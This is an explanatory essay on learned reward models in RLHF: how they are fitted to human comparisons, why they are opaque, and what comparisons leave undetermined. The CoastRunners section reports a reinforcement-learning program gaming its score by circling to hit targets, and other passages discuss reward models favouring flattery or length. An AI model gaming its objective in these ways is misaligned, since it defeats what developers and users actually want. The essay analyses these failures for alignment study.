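# Learned reward models as explicit but opaque objectives

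## What does it mean to write an objective down as a neural network?

A reward model is a neural network that takes an output of another AI system, such as a chatbot's answer to a question, and returns a single number meant to express how good that output is. Developers use this number as an objective by training or steering the other system to produce outputs that score higher. The practice belongs to reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program tries actions, receives a numerical reward, and changes to get more of it. The best-known form of the practice is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare pairs of outputs and a network learns from their choices to score new outputs. RLHF became widely known through ChatGPT, a chatbot OpenAI released in 2022.

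Reinforcement learning began with hand-written objectives, which are goals stated as code or a formula. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) uses the example of a thermostat that should hold a room at 70°F. Its reward is 1 when the temperature is within two degrees of the target and 0 otherwise. The survey *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Wan and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated walking robot whose reward combines a term for surviving, a term for moving forward and a penalty for control effort. A designer can easily get such a formula wrong, and Yu and colleagues warn of unpredictable behaviour when that happens, but anyone can read the formula and argue with it.

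Nobody knows how to write a formula for much of what people want from a chatbot. In February 2025, Lambert asked two chatbots for a short poem about an optimistic goldfish, printed both poems, and asked his readers which was better. Most people can answer that, but hardly anyone could write down a rule that gives their answer for the next pair of poems. RLHF uses people's judgements in place of such a rule. The true objective, whatever the designers really want from the system, remains unwritten, and the reward model is a proxy for it, fitted to those judgements.

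### From comparisons to a score

RLHF starts from a language model already trained to answer questions by imitating example answers. Developers give it a set of prompts, have it write two or more answers to each, and ask a judge which answer is better. The resulting records are the preference data. InstructGPT, the 2022 OpenAI model whose recipe became standard, used about 33,000 prompts at this stage, according to Lambert. Its judges ranked four to nine answers at a time, and a ranking of nine answers gives 36 pairwise comparisons.

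The next step is to build a network that can score an answer. Developers rarely start from nothing. They take the language model itself, which turns a text into a long internal vector before predicting the next word, and attach a small extra layer that turns the vector at the end of the text into one number. *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) describes this as the usual practice. At first the number is meaningless. Training gives it a meaning by way of the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical formula from 1952 that converts the difference between two scores into the probability that a judge prefers one item to the other:

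$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A} + e^{r_B}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

Here $r_A$ and $r_B$ are the scores of two answers to the same prompt. Suppose A scores 2.0 and B scores 1.0. The difference is 1.0, and the formula gives 1 / (1 + 0.37), or 0.73, so the reward model predicts that judges will pick A about 73 times in 100. Scores of 102 and 101 would give the same prediction, because only the difference enters the formula. A score of 2.0 on its own therefore doesn't indicate whether an answer is good.

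To fit the network, developers minimize the average of the following loss over all the pairs in the preference data, where $r_c$ is the score of the answer that the judge chose and $r_r$ the score of the one that the judge rejected:

$$L = -\log \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_c - r_r)}}$$

If the judge in the example picked A, the loss is 0.31. If the judge picked B, against the prediction, the loss is 1.31 and the correction to the weights is larger. Each correction raises the chosen answer's score relative to the rejected one's. When judges disagree, the scores settle at the gap that minimises the average loss, which is 1.0 if 73 per cent of them prefer A. More generally, training moves the model's predicted win rates towards the win rates in the data (*The Principles of Diffusion Models*, 2025).

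The formula relies on an assumption about people. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) explains that it treats each choice as the result of a hidden reward for each answer plus random noise of a particular shape. Lambert calls this a useful approximation that often works well, which seems about right as a claim about prediction. The formula can predict fairly well which answer a judge will pick even if nobody has a table of rewards in their head.

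### Training the policy against the score

The model that developers want to improve is called the policy. It is usually a copy of the same question-answering model from which they built the reward model. In each round of training, the policy answers a fresh batch of prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the policy's weights so that the words in high-scoring answers become more probable and the words in low-scoring ones less so. This often repeats for thousands of batches. No person looks at these answers during training, and developers use a reward model to avoid paying people to judge them.

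Developers do not let the policy chase the score freely. The standard objective has two parts:

$$\max_{\pi} \; \mathbb{E}\left[r(x, y)\right] - \beta \, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\left(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\right)$$

The first part is the average score of the policy $\pi$ over prompts $x$ and answers $y$. The second is a penalty on the KL divergence, which measures how far the policy's distribution of answers has moved from that of a frozen copy of the starting model, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$. The divergence is measured in nats, each corresponding to a factor of about 2.7 in probability. The developers choose the number $\beta$, which sets the penalty per nat.

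In practice, training subtracts the penalty from each answer's score. Suppose an answer scores 2.0, $\beta$ is 0.1, and the policy has become 148 times as likely to write this answer as the starting model was. The natural log of 148 is about 5, so the penalty is 0.5 and the answer counts as 1.5. The penalty is there because the reward model learned from comparisons of fairly ordinary answers, and a policy that moves far enough into unfamiliar text can raise its score while its answers get worse.

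Lambert derives what a policy would look like if this training succeeded perfectly. The ideal policy multiplies the starting model's probability for each answer by $e^{r/\beta}$, then rescales so the probabilities sum to one. If the starting model was equally likely to write the earlier answers A and B, which scored 2.0 and 1.0, then with $\beta$ at 1 the ideal policy favours A by 2.7 to 1, matching the judges' 73 per cent preference. With $\beta$ at 0.1 it favours A by about 22,000 to 1. The reward model is the same in both cases, so even under perfect training the score alone does not determine what the policy does. The objective also includes the starting model and the size of the penalty, and a small penalty can turn a mild majority preference among judges into a near-certainty in the product.

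### Choosing by the score instead of training on it

A developer can use a reward model without changing any model's weights. In best-of-n sampling, the language model writes n answers to a prompt, the reward model scores them all, and the user receives the one with the highest score. Lambert reports that techniques like this are common in the "Pro" tiers of chat products, which use extra computation on each query.

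Best-of-n is about the smallest possible example of a planner, a program that generates candidate plans, scores them and acts on the ones that score well. Planners for games or robots usually look several moves ahead, and there a score for finished outcomes is not enough, since the program has to break off most lines of play long before they end. It needs an estimate of how an unfinished situation will turn out. A learned network that supplies the estimate is a critic, or value function. Formally, its output is the expected sum of the rewards still to come from a given state:

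$$V(s_t) = \mathbb{E}\left[r_t + r_{t+1} + r_{t+2} + \dots \mid s_t\right]$$

(Many versions also discount later rewards by a constant factor per step.)

Developers typically train a critic on trial runs, adjusting its estimate for each state towards the total reward that followed. Those rewards depend on the policy, so the correct estimates change whenever the policy does. A reward model fitted to a fixed set of comparisons has targets that stay the same. The two networks can look almost identical, since both can be language models with one extra layer, but the critic predicts the grade that the reward model gives to a finished answer.

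Critics matter because they guide behaviour. In *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*, part of his lecture notes, Lambert quotes a 2009 paper by Singh, Lewis and Barto on systems that form value functions, in which "decisions are made to cause transitions to higher-valued states". Process reward models play a similar role for language models. They score each step in a chain of reasoning, so a search program can abandon a line of argument once a step scores badly.

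A learned objective can thus be used at two different stages of a system's life. In RLHF it is a training signal. Once training ends, developers set the reward model aside and deploy the policy, so deleting the reward model would not change the chatbot's answers. Proximal Policy Optimization, the algorithm used in much of the early RLHF work, also trains a critic to estimate how much reward remains at each word of an answer, and developers set that critic aside too. Any influence the reward model's score had remains in the policy's weights, along with the effects of earlier training.

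In best-of-n sampling, or in a planner that searches against a critic, the system consults the learned objective each time it acts, so replacing the network's file changes the system's choices from the next query. The same network can also provide the reward for training a policy, and Lambert lists both reranking and training reward as normal uses of a Bradley–Terry reward model. But the network's value as evidence differs a good deal between the two uses. A planner uses the score to make each decision, though the choice also depends on which candidates the program generates and how it predicts their results. For a trained policy, the score was used during training and is not part of how the policy now chooses.

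### Explicit and opaque at once

A reward model is stored as a file, which makes it explicit in a way that a judge's taste in poems or a company's idea of helpfulness is not. Engineers can copy the file and send it to a colleague, who will get the same score for the same text, up to rounding. They can use it to score any output, including ones that no system has yet produced. They can also differentiate it, which means computing how the score would respond to a small change in any number inside the network or in the vectors that represent the input text.

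Unlike with the thermostat, someone can have a reward model's complete objective without understanding it. The last step of the model's computation is easy to read. It multiplies each entry of the final internal vector by a fixed weight and adds up the results. But those entries, typically thousands of them, have no labels, and they come out of a language model with billions of weights. The file has no line for honesty and no coefficient for length. By Lambert's account, the single number compresses helpfulness, honesty, tone, format, length and taste, along with the annotators' psychology and culture and the interface they used.

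The loss function is easy to read, but it does not state what the model rewards either. It specifies how to fit a score to the judges' choices, and it would be the same if the judges had favored flattery. A reader who knows the architecture, the loss and all the weights still has no statement of what raises the score.

This opacity is different from secrecy, but the two are easy to confuse because reward models have been both opaque and secret. In *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback*, Lambert, Gilbert and Zick (2023) complained that while outsiders tested the finished chatbots heavily, developers had rarely released or rigorously evaluated the reward models behind them. Publishing the weights ends the secrecy but still leaves the reader with billions of numbers to interpret.

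### Where the method came from

People had trained programs from human ratings and rankings for years before RLHF had a name, mostly on small problems. Christiano, Leike and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind scaled the idea up to deep neural networks in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017). Their motivating examples were physical tasks such as scrambling an egg, which nobody knows how to express as a function of a robot's sensor readings. Having a person reward every action was impractical because reinforcement learning needs hundreds or thousands of hours of experience.

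Christiano and colleagues learned a reward from human comparisons and trained a policy on it. Contractors watched pairs of clips, one to two seconds long, of a simulated robot or an Atari game, and took three to five seconds to pick the better one. The researchers used the Bradley–Terry formula to fit a reward network to these choices. They compared the network's scores to Elo ratings in chess, where the gap between two players' ratings predicts who will win. They trained the policy and the reward network side by side, so that judges kept seeing clips of the policy's latest behaviour, and they found that this stopped the policy from exploiting weaknesses in the learned reward. People had to give feedback on less than one per cent of the agent's interactions with its environment. About an hour of feedback was enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip, for which the researchers saw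 no obvious way to write a reward by hand.

Starting in 2019, researchers at OpenAI extended the method to language models, first for tasks such as summarizing text and then, with InstructGPT, for following instructions in general.

### Reward models in 2025 and 2026

Developers now use other objectives as well as learned reward models. In the September 2026 edition of his book, Lambert describes RLHF as one component of a longer process. The fastest-growing method alongside it is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks the output, for example by comparing a final number with the known solution or by running code against tests. Such a check is a traditional hand-written objective. It works for problems that have a right answer, and developers of models that reason through mathematics and programming have recently put much of their effort into such problems.

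That leaves the reward model to judge qualities that no program can check, chiefly style, tone and general helpfulness. DeepSeek R1, a Chinese reasoning model from 2025, for example, was first trained at large scale on checkable problems. The last stage of training combined such problems with reward models trained on general preferences. Reward models also serve as filters. In rejection sampling, developers generate perhaps 10 to 30 answers per prompt, keep those that score best, and train the language model to imitate them. The technique also applies to images. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* describes the same reward model and the same KL penalty for the diffusion models that generate them.

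Reward models can also learn from comparisons made by language models, or by models that handle both images and text, and Yu and colleagues survey this work. Some developers drop the separate reward model and ask a language model to grade outputs directly, following written instructions or a checklist for the particular prompt. People can read the instructions, but the network that applies them is as opaque as any other. Lambert finds that these graders tend to score lower than dedicated reward models on reward-model benchmarks, though that may change as language models improve.

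Two other developments make the reward model harder to locate. Direct Preference Optimization, a method from 2023, trains the policy directly on the preference pairs, so developers who use it never produce a separate scorer to store or query. Several 2026 recipes train a set of specialist models, nine for Kimi K3 and more than ten for DeepSeek V4, and then train a single student model to learn from all of them. The model people use can then be a step removed from any score used to train its teachers. Lambert notes that the developers of the most complex models have not released full training details, so the public does not know how much of the training of ChatGPT or Claude still uses a learned reward model.

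## What would count as knowing what a system is aiming at?

People often know what someone is aiming at without being able to predict what they will do. In the blog post *Belief in Intelligence*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of advanced AI, gives the example of a friend driving him to the airport in a city he doesn't know. He can't tell at each junction whether the car will turn left, right or go straight on, but he is confident that it will end up at the airport. He would be just as confident if the friend lived in another part of the city and every turn were different.

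He makes the same point about chess. He plays too weakly to tell Garry Kasparov, the former world champion, from an ordinary grandmaster by their moves. In any position he would guess the same move for both, the best one he could find. He still believes that Kasparov is the better player, and this belief has content because it leads him to expect the game to end in a position that counts as a win for Kasparov. A draw or a loss would be evidence against it.

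### Predicting the result but not the moves

The entry *Vingean uncertainty* in Arbital, an online reference work on AI alignment, applies the argument to machines. Anyone who could predict every move of Deep Blue, the IBM chess computer that beat Kasparov in 1997, could play as well as Deep Blue by making those moves. Its programmers could not play that well, so they could not have predicted all its moves, but they still knew that it would try to win.

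Knowing that Deep Blue is trying to win helps an observer forecast the result of a game in a way that probabilities for its individual moves do not. Arbital illustrates this with an imaginary machine. Suppose an observer writes down, at every turn, a probability for each move that Deep Blue might make. An observer with no idea what it will play can give each of 20 legal moves 5 per cent. A second machine, RandomBlue, then picks its moves at random using exactly those probabilities. The observer has the same expectations about each machine's next move, but expects to lose to Deep Blue and to beat RandomBlue. An unlikely move from Deep Blue also suggests that it has found something the observer missed, while an unlikely move from RandomBlue is probably a blunder.

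Readers of *Belief in Intelligence* objected that none of this requires intelligence. Nobody can trace a pinball's path off the bumpers, but everyone knows it will end up in the hole at the bottom. Another reader answered that the chances of each bounce are enough to work out where the ball ends up, while the chances of each of Kasparov's moves are not enough to work out how the game ends. A third reader's thermostat example is harder to dismiss. When the thermostat is set to 20°C, he can predict the room's temperature indefinitely, but not when the heating will switch on, because that depends on the weather and how many people are in the room. He seems to be right that the argument covers anything that adjusts its actions to reach a result. This makes the argument more useful here, since it can apply to a planner or a chatbot whether or not it is intelligent.

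The forecast rests on three premises:

- The system chooses its actions according to how well they serve some criterion.
- It is good enough at this, in its actual surroundings, to succeed.
- The observer can tell which outcomes satisfy the criterion without having to ask the system.

Yudkowsky spells out the first two premises for the driver, who must want him to catch his flight and must plan well and know the city. The last premise is easy to overlook because it is obviously true in his examples. Everyone can recognize an airport, and anyone who knows the rules of chess can tell from the final board who won. He touches on this premise when he writes of Kasparov, "I know his success criterion".

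To see how much depends on that premise, suppose the friend is instead following a sealed device that gives a number for any address anyone types in. The friend is driving to whichever address in the city has the highest number. The passenger knows that the friend wants to get there and drives well. He can correctly predict that the car will stop somewhere with a high number, but he doesn't know whether to pack for a flight or for the beach.

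The passenger might learn something about the goal by watching. Arbital notes that an observer who finds a compact description of what an agent's past actions brought about may infer that this was the goal and expect more of the same. If ten trips by ten different routes all end at the airport, the airport is a good guess. But all ten trips would also fit a preference for large car parks, and the passenger won't find out which is right until a trip where the two goals would lead to different places.

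### Five levels of goal knowledge

"Knowing what a system is aiming at" can mean several different things, and an observer can have some of them without the others. It helps to separate five levels. (They are a working distinction introduced here, and not standard terminology.)

1. The observer can compute the score of any given outcome.
2. The observer can predict which of two outcomes will score higher, before running the scorer.
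3. The observer can explain in human terms why it scores higher, with a reason that holds up when someone changes the feature in question and leaves the rest alone.
4. The observer can describe the outcomes that score highest of all those the system could bring about, including outcomes that nobody has seen yet.
5. The observer can say that the system pursues the score, meaning that it chooses its actions because of how they score.

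Someone can have a later level of knowledge without the earlier ones. A developer who runs best-of-n sampling knows that the system pursues the score, because they wrote the line of code that picks the highest-scoring answer, but may have little idea what the score favours. The airport passenger, by contrast, can describe the best outcome and knows that his friend is pursuing it, but couldn't put a score on being halfway down a particular street. A forecast like his needs only the last two levels and some confidence in the driver's skill.

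Predicting which of two answers a reward model will score higher is also much easier than describing the answers it scores highest. Suppose one answer in a million has some odd property that makes the model give it an enormous score, and an observer who doesn't know about the property correctly predicts every comparison that doesn't involve such an answer. Only about two in a million randomly chosen pairs contain one, so the observer would almost certainly get a perfect mark on a test of ordinary pairs. But a system that draws a million answers and keeps the highest-scoring one will end up with an odd answer about 63 per cent of the time, and each time the observer will be wrong about what the system produces.

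### Deep Blue

*Deep Blue* (Campbell, Hoane and Hsu, 2001) attributes the machine's victory to several factors, including a single-chip chess search engine, many such chips running in parallel, and a complex evaluation function. The machine examined about 200 million positions a second. The evaluation function served as a critic for these positions, but engineers had written it by hand. They tried to include every consideration they could find in chess books, added more to cover the known weaknesses of chess computers, and tuned the weights. They also coded the rules of chess, including the condition for winning.

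Only the win condition should be called Deep Blue's goal, although its evaluation function might look like one too. If the evaluation function had overrated rooks, the machine would have given up too much to keep them. Its engineers would not have concluded that Deep Blue cared about rooks for their own sake. They would have called this a mistake, because it would lose games, and corrected the weight. They could use the rules of chess to tell a bad estimate from a different goal.

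Deep Blue's engineers had all five kinds of knowledge. They could compute a score, compare two positions, and explain the difference by pointing to the terms that produced it. They knew that no outcome beats checkmate, and they had written the search that looked for it. But they couldn't be sure Deep Blue was good enough to win. It won the six-game match by 3½ points to 2½, so anyone forecasting the result beforehand should have had modest confidence.

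### Stockfish and its neural network

Stockfish is a free, volunteer-maintained chess engine that has been among the strongest in the world for years. According to the simplified explanation in the Stockfish FAQ, the program searches through its own moves and the opponent's replies, assigns a value to each resulting position, and picks the move that leads to the best value after the opponent's best reply. For Stockfish's first twelve years, that value came from a formula, which the project's *Introducing NNUE Evaluation* describes as a function of various chess concepts "handcrafted by experts".

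On 6 August 2020 the developers added a neural network that could supply the value instead. It takes basic information about the board as input, and the developers had trained it on evaluations of millions of positions. In one test of 60,000 games, the version with the network won 24,193 and lost 8,543 against the version with the formula, and the rest were draws. Stockfish 12, the first release to include the network, came out in September 2020. The developers deleted the old formula in mid-2023, and Stockfish 16.1, in 2024, was the first release without it.

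Users lost the ability to trace a position's value back to named chess concepts, and now get the output of a network. The evaluation has also moved further from human chess knowledge since then. The developers trained Stockfish 19, released in September 2026, on hundreds of billions of positions, all scored by a network from another engine, Leela. Stockfish's network therefore imitates Leela's when it values a quiet position.

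But Stockfish's goal was as clear after August 2020 as before. Although the explanations for individual scores became much worse, the description of the best outcome stayed the same because it came from the rules of chess, not the evaluation. People can still read the code that searches for that outcome.

The rules also let the developers confirm that the network was an improvement by counting wins, without understanding how it worked. Chess programs traditionally measured an advantage in pawns, but the network's values depend much less on counting pieces, so the Stockfish developers tied its scores to game results. A score of 1.00 now means a 50 per cent chance of winning against an equally strong opponent at a particular speed of play. The developers refit the scale as the engine changes. According to Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20260901-1504* (2026), a refit in September 2026 set 304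 of the engine's internal units equal to 1.00 and altered only the displayed numbers. A score of 200.00, at the top of the scale, means that the engine has reached a position listed as won in a tablebase, a database of endgames that computers have solved.

The rules also expose the network's mistakes. In a fortress, the weaker side can't make progress but can't lose either, so an evaluation that favours the stronger side may be badly wrong. Stockfish 18 handles fortresses and stalemates much better than earlier versions, partly because its search now corrects the network's values using patterns it finds as it runs. People have beaten superhuman Go programs by exploiting more dramatic flaws in their learned judgement, but still took the programs to be trying to win.

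Even when a system's goal is known, a forecast based on it can fail if the system isn't good enough at achieving it. Stockfish discards more than 90 per cent of its available moves so that it can look further ahead. According to the Stockfish FAQ, it therefore misses some short forced checkmates that an exhaustive search would find. The forecast also depends on the opponent. Stockfish is almost certain to beat a human, but a draw is the sensible forecast when it plays an engine of similar strength from a balanced opening.

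### A readable score that surprised its users

An observer can read a system's objective and still not know what the system is aiming at, as an experiment at OpenAI shows. In *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), Jack Clark and Dario Amodei describe using reinforcement learning to train a program to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing game. Most people take the aim of the game to be finishing the race quickly, ahead of the other boats. But the game gives points for hitting targets laid out along the route, not for progress around the course.

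The researchers assumed that a high score would go with finishing the race, and they included the game in an internal benchmark of racing games. The program found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and repeatedly knock over three targets, timing each pass so that they had just reappeared. Its boat caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way. The program scored on average 20 per cent higher than human players, and higher than was possible by completing the course normally.

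The CoastRunners scoring rule was easy to understand. Anyone could compute a run's score, predict which of two runs would score higher by counting the targets hit, and explain the result in a sentence. The researchers still got the highest-scoring behaviour wrong. In chess, the rule for winning describes the best outcome, so anyone who has read it knows what that outcome is. The CoastRunners rule instead awards points along the way. Which behaviour earns the most points depends on where the targets are and how soon they reappear, and the rule specifies neither. Someone who had read the rule would still have had to solve the game to know which behaviour would score highest.

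DeepMind (2020) explains the case as a failure of reward shaping, the practice of giving a program some reward on the way to a goal to make the goal easier to learn. Such rewards can change which behaviour is best unless they are "potential-based". In the simplest version, the designer gives each state $s$ of the game a number $\Phi(s)$, such as the distance covered along the course, and pays the program the change in that number at each step:

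$$F(s, s') = \Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

When a boat circles back to its starting state, the rewards on the way out and the way back cancel, so the loop earns nothing. The rewards for hitting targets in CoastRunners did not cancel this way. Suppose the full course has 40 targets and a loop of the lagoon has three. After 14 loops, the circling boat has hit 42 targets, more than a boat that finished the race, and it can keep going for as long as the game lasts.

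The researchers would not have seen the problem in past behaviour either. Human players mostly raced around the course and hit targets as they went, so a record of their games would fit "finish the race" and "hit as many targets as possible" about equally well. The difference showed only when a player hit targets without trying to finish the race.

The readable rule did help once the researchers had watched the boat circling, because they could look at how the game awarded points and see what had happened. OpenAI's suggested remedies give up some of that advantage. Clark and Amodei thought that a very small amount of human feedback might have stopped the circling, and Christiano and colleagues tried this approach the following year. Clark and Amodei also suggested inferring a "common sense" reward from many similar games, but warned that a reward inferred by neural networks might have "unnatural"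 regions of high reward that match no reasonable goal. The boat might circle under such a reward too, and the researchers would have no readable rule to explain why.

### A reward model for good answers

A chatbot's reward model scores how good an answer is. Anyone with the model file can compute the scores, but nobody can explain them by pointing to labelled terms, as Deep Blue's engineers could with its evaluation function. An observer can often guess which of two answers will score higher by judging which is better, at least when the difference is plain. With best-of-n sampling, the developers know that the system pursues the score, because it generates several answers and selects the one that scores highest. Training a policy on the scores doesn't by itself show that the policy pursues them.

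The largest gap in our knowledge concerns the answers a reward model would score highest. Nobody can describe them from the weights, and no rule outside the network specifies what they should be. When Stockfish's network overrates a fortress, the game ends in a draw and everyone can see the error. A reward model can also give a flattering answer a high score, but nothing in its file marks this as an error, because the answer is one that the objective favours. It is a mistake only by comparison with the developers' true objective, which is unwritten.

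One could reply that people do have an independent criterion, their own judgement. A reader can see that an answer is good, much as a chess player can see checkmate. This reply is partly right, because "the chatbot will give a good answer" is a real forecast that a bad answer would count against. People disagree more about whether an answer is good than about whether a position is checkmate, but they can still recognise plenty of bad answers.

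The chatbot's answers were selected using a different criterion from the one its readers apply. A chess program tries to satisfy the same condition that spectators use to judge the result. With a reward model, the program's criterion is the score, while readers use their own judgement. The two agree on many ordinary answers because developers fitted the score to human judgements. As CoastRunners showed, a strong optimizer may find an outcome on which two such criteria disagree.

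Arbital points out that as a program gets more capable, observers become less sure of its exact actions and more sure of the final outcome. A stronger chess engine, for example, is more likely to win. Similarly, a system that is better at optimizing against a reward model is more likely to get a high score. Whether it is also more likely to give a good answer depends on how well the reward model matches people's judgement on answers that nobody has written yet.

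## How much do human comparisons settle about what the reward model values?

A reward model is trained on people's comparisons, which anyone who has the data can read. An observer who can't interpret the network might therefore study the comparisons instead. How much they would learn depends on how many different reward functions fit the same comparisons.

### Scores that no comparison can tell apart

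Suppose someone edits a reward model so that it adds 50 to the score of every answer to a cooking question and subtracts 10 from every answer to a tax question. The new score is $r'(x, y) = r(x, y) + c(x)$, where $c(x)$ can be any number that depends only on the prompt. The Bradley–Terry formula uses the difference between two answers to the same prompt, and there the added number cancels:

$$r'(x, A) - r'(x, B) = [r(x, A) + c(x)] - [r(x, B) + c(x)] = r(x, A) - r(x, B)$$

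The edited model predicts the same win rates and has the same loss on any preference data, so no comparison can reveal the edit.

*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma et al., 2023) shows that the edit also leaves the optimal policy unchanged. Adding $c(x)$ multiplies the probability of every answer to the prompt by the same factor, which cancels when the probabilities are rescaled to sum to one. Best-of-n sampling still picks the same answer too.

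The added number matters to anyone who compares scores across prompts. A cooking answer that scores 8 may still be worse than a tax answer that scores 3. *ResponseRank* (2025) notes that scores are comparable only between items connected by similar training comparisons. A developer who builds a training set from the highest-scoring answers overall, rather than the highest-scoring answer to each prompt, is selecting partly on the added number, which the data did not determine.

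### Harmless and harmful ambiguity

Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, offer a general test of whether this kind of ambiguity matters. They take two reward functions that would produce exactly the same data, however much of it people collected, and ask whether both give the same result in the intended use. The ambiguity is harmless if the answer is yes for every such pair:

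$$f(R_1) = f(R_2) \;\Rightarrow\; g(R_1) = g(R_2)$$

Here $f$ maps a reward function to the data it would produce, and $g$ maps the same reward function to whatever the developer wants from it, such as the best policy.

Suppose judges make unlimited comparisons between complete runs of behaviour, such as a boat's whole race, and choose as the Bradley–Terry formula predicts. Their choices still don't determine whether the reward includes potential-based shaping that gives all starting states the same potential. This ambiguity is harmless because such shaping doesn't change which behaviour is best. The choices also don't determine the reward for anything that can't happen in the training environment, which matters only if someone uses the reward where those things can happen. If the new environment is very different, the reward there depends mostly on which solutions the learning algorithm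 tends to find.

A judge who sometimes errs can reveal more about values than one who never does. Suppose a perfectly consistent judge always prefers answer A to B and B to C. Values of 10, 9 and 0 would explain these choices, and so would 10, 1 and 0. But the two sets recommend different behaviour when a planner has to choose between B for certain and a coin toss between A and C, which is worth 5 on average. The planner should take B under the first set and toss the coin under the second. If the judge instead made errors as the Bradley–Terry model predicts, more often when two answers are closer in value, the error rate would show how far apart the answers were.

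Skalse and colleagues' theorems assume unlimited data and judges who choose as the formula says, but chatbot developers have neither. Even a large dataset covers a tiny fraction of the answers a chatbot could write, so many more reward models fit it than the theorems allow for.

### A scorer that values only length

Suppose a dataset has 100 pairs of answers, each with one correct and one wrong. The judge always preferred the correct answer, which was also the longer one in 95 of the pairs. A scorer that scores only by correctness would agree with the judge on all 100 pairs, and one that scores only by length would agree on 95. The length-based scorer would also always score a long wrong answer above a short correct one.

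The correctness scorer does get a lower loss than the length scorer. Suppose each scores its preferred answer 2.94 higher than the other answer, which is the lead that minimises the length scorer's loss. The average loss is then 0.05 for correctness and 0.20 for length. Training therefore favours correctness if the network can identify which answers are correct. But checking a drug dosage is much harder than counting words, and for a network that can't do it, length may be the best available predictor of the judge's choices. The five exceptions would then look like mistakes by a judge who prefers long answers.

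A score of 95 per cent would alarm nobody, because real preference data are much noisier than that score implies. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) cite an accuracy of about 72 per cent for a reward model with 52 billion weights, trained on data from Anthropic's public hh-rlhf dataset. They also fitted a simple regression to the helpfulness part of that dataset, using 23 named features such as truthfulness and empathy, and it ordered 71.3 per cent of unseen pairs correctly. The two models were about equally accurate despite their difference in size, so we can learn little from accuracy alone about what a reward model is using.

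More data of the same kind wouldn't expose the length scorer, because it would still get 95 per cent on a million pairs. The problem would show up after optimization, when a policy trained on the scorer had learned to write at length. In general, low error on training comparisons doesn't ensure good behaviour after optimization. Developers could avoid rewarding length by collecting pairs in which the short answer is right and the long one wrong, but they would first have to suspect that length was the problem.

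### Pooling judges who disagree

Preference datasets usually combine the choices of many people, and the reward model's input doesn't identify who made each choice. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a judge's choice but isn't an input to the reward model. Its example is an imagined chatbot that advises American students on applying to college. The developers ask customers whether they like answers that mention the Pell Grant, a form of aid for low-income students. Most of the customers are well off and would rather read about something else.

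Suppose that 80 per cent of customers lose 1 unit of value when an answer mentions the grant, and 20 per cent gain 20 units. The mention is worth 3.2 units on average, but four in five comparisons favour the answer without it, so the reward model scores that answer 1.39 higher. If the poorer students gained only 2 units, the average would be −0.4, and leaving the grant out would be better on average. The comparisons would be the same in both cases. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the ordering by average value from comparisons like these, even with unlimited data.

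They also show that if developers compare all pairs equally often, the reward model instead ranks answers by their Borda count, a voting rule that scores each answer by its average chance of beating the others. This ranking matches the ranking by average value when disagreement adds the same kind of random noise to every answer. It tends to go wrong when a minority cares intensely about something, as with the grant, although Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that catering to people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous too.

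The choice of which pairs to compare can also change the ranking. Suppose that three equal groups of judges rank three answers A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B. Two thirds of them prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. If developers collect only A–B and B–C comparisons, the fitted scores fall by 0.69 at each step, and the model predicts that 80 per cent of judges will prefer A to C, but only 33 per cent do. If developers collect only B–C and C–A comparisons, B gets the highest score. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) proves more generally that whenever no set of scores matches people's preferences exactly, the best-fitting reward model depends on how developers sampled the answers. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026) found such cycles, beyond what sampling noise would explain, in votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots'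 answers.

The instructions given to judges can also be hidden context. Anthropic asked judges which answer was more helpful and honest for half of the hh-rlhf comparisons, and which was less harmful for the other half. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models on each half and on both together, then tested the models on jailbreaks, prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers.

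| Training data | Scored the harmful answer above the safe one | Accuracy on helpfulness pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |

The combined model favoured the harmful answer in a quarter of cases. Neither group of judges had a rule that would produce that figure, which came from merging two sets of instructions into one number.

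Some of the lost information is recoverable. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained a version that gives each answer a range of possible scores, and the ranges showed much more unexplained disagreement for the combined data than for either half. Choosing answers by the low end of the range cut the jailbreak figure from 32.1 to 13.4 per cent in one variant, with no loss of helpfulness accuracy. But *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) shows that comparisons alone don't determine both the average and the spread of the scores. It addresses this by adding estimates of how likely each answer, judged on its own, is to clear each of two fixed thresholds. According to the survey *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026), comparisons of two answers also can't identify different types of judge, so developers need rankings of three or more. InstructGPT's developers had such rankings,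 but splitting them into anonymous pairs discards the evidence that one person made all the choices.

### What judges miss and what they lean towards

Even a single judge's choices can have several explanations. Xing writes the log-odds of a choice, which the standard method reads as the difference between the two scores, as

$$\ell = \eta + \beta\,\Delta$$

where $\Delta$ is the difference in value that the judge would find after careful thought, $\beta$ measures how much attention they paid (it isn't the penalty $\beta$ from policy training), and $\eta$ is a leaning towards one answer for some other reason, such as its format. Suppose judges pick A over B 73 per cent of the time, so that $\ell$ is 1. Perhaps A is better by 1 and they paid full attention. Perhaps A is better by 4, but they paid a quarter of the attention needed. Or A is no better at all, and they like bullet points. Xing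 proves that comparisons alone can't separate these explanations, and that a consistent leaning simply becomes part of the fitted score.

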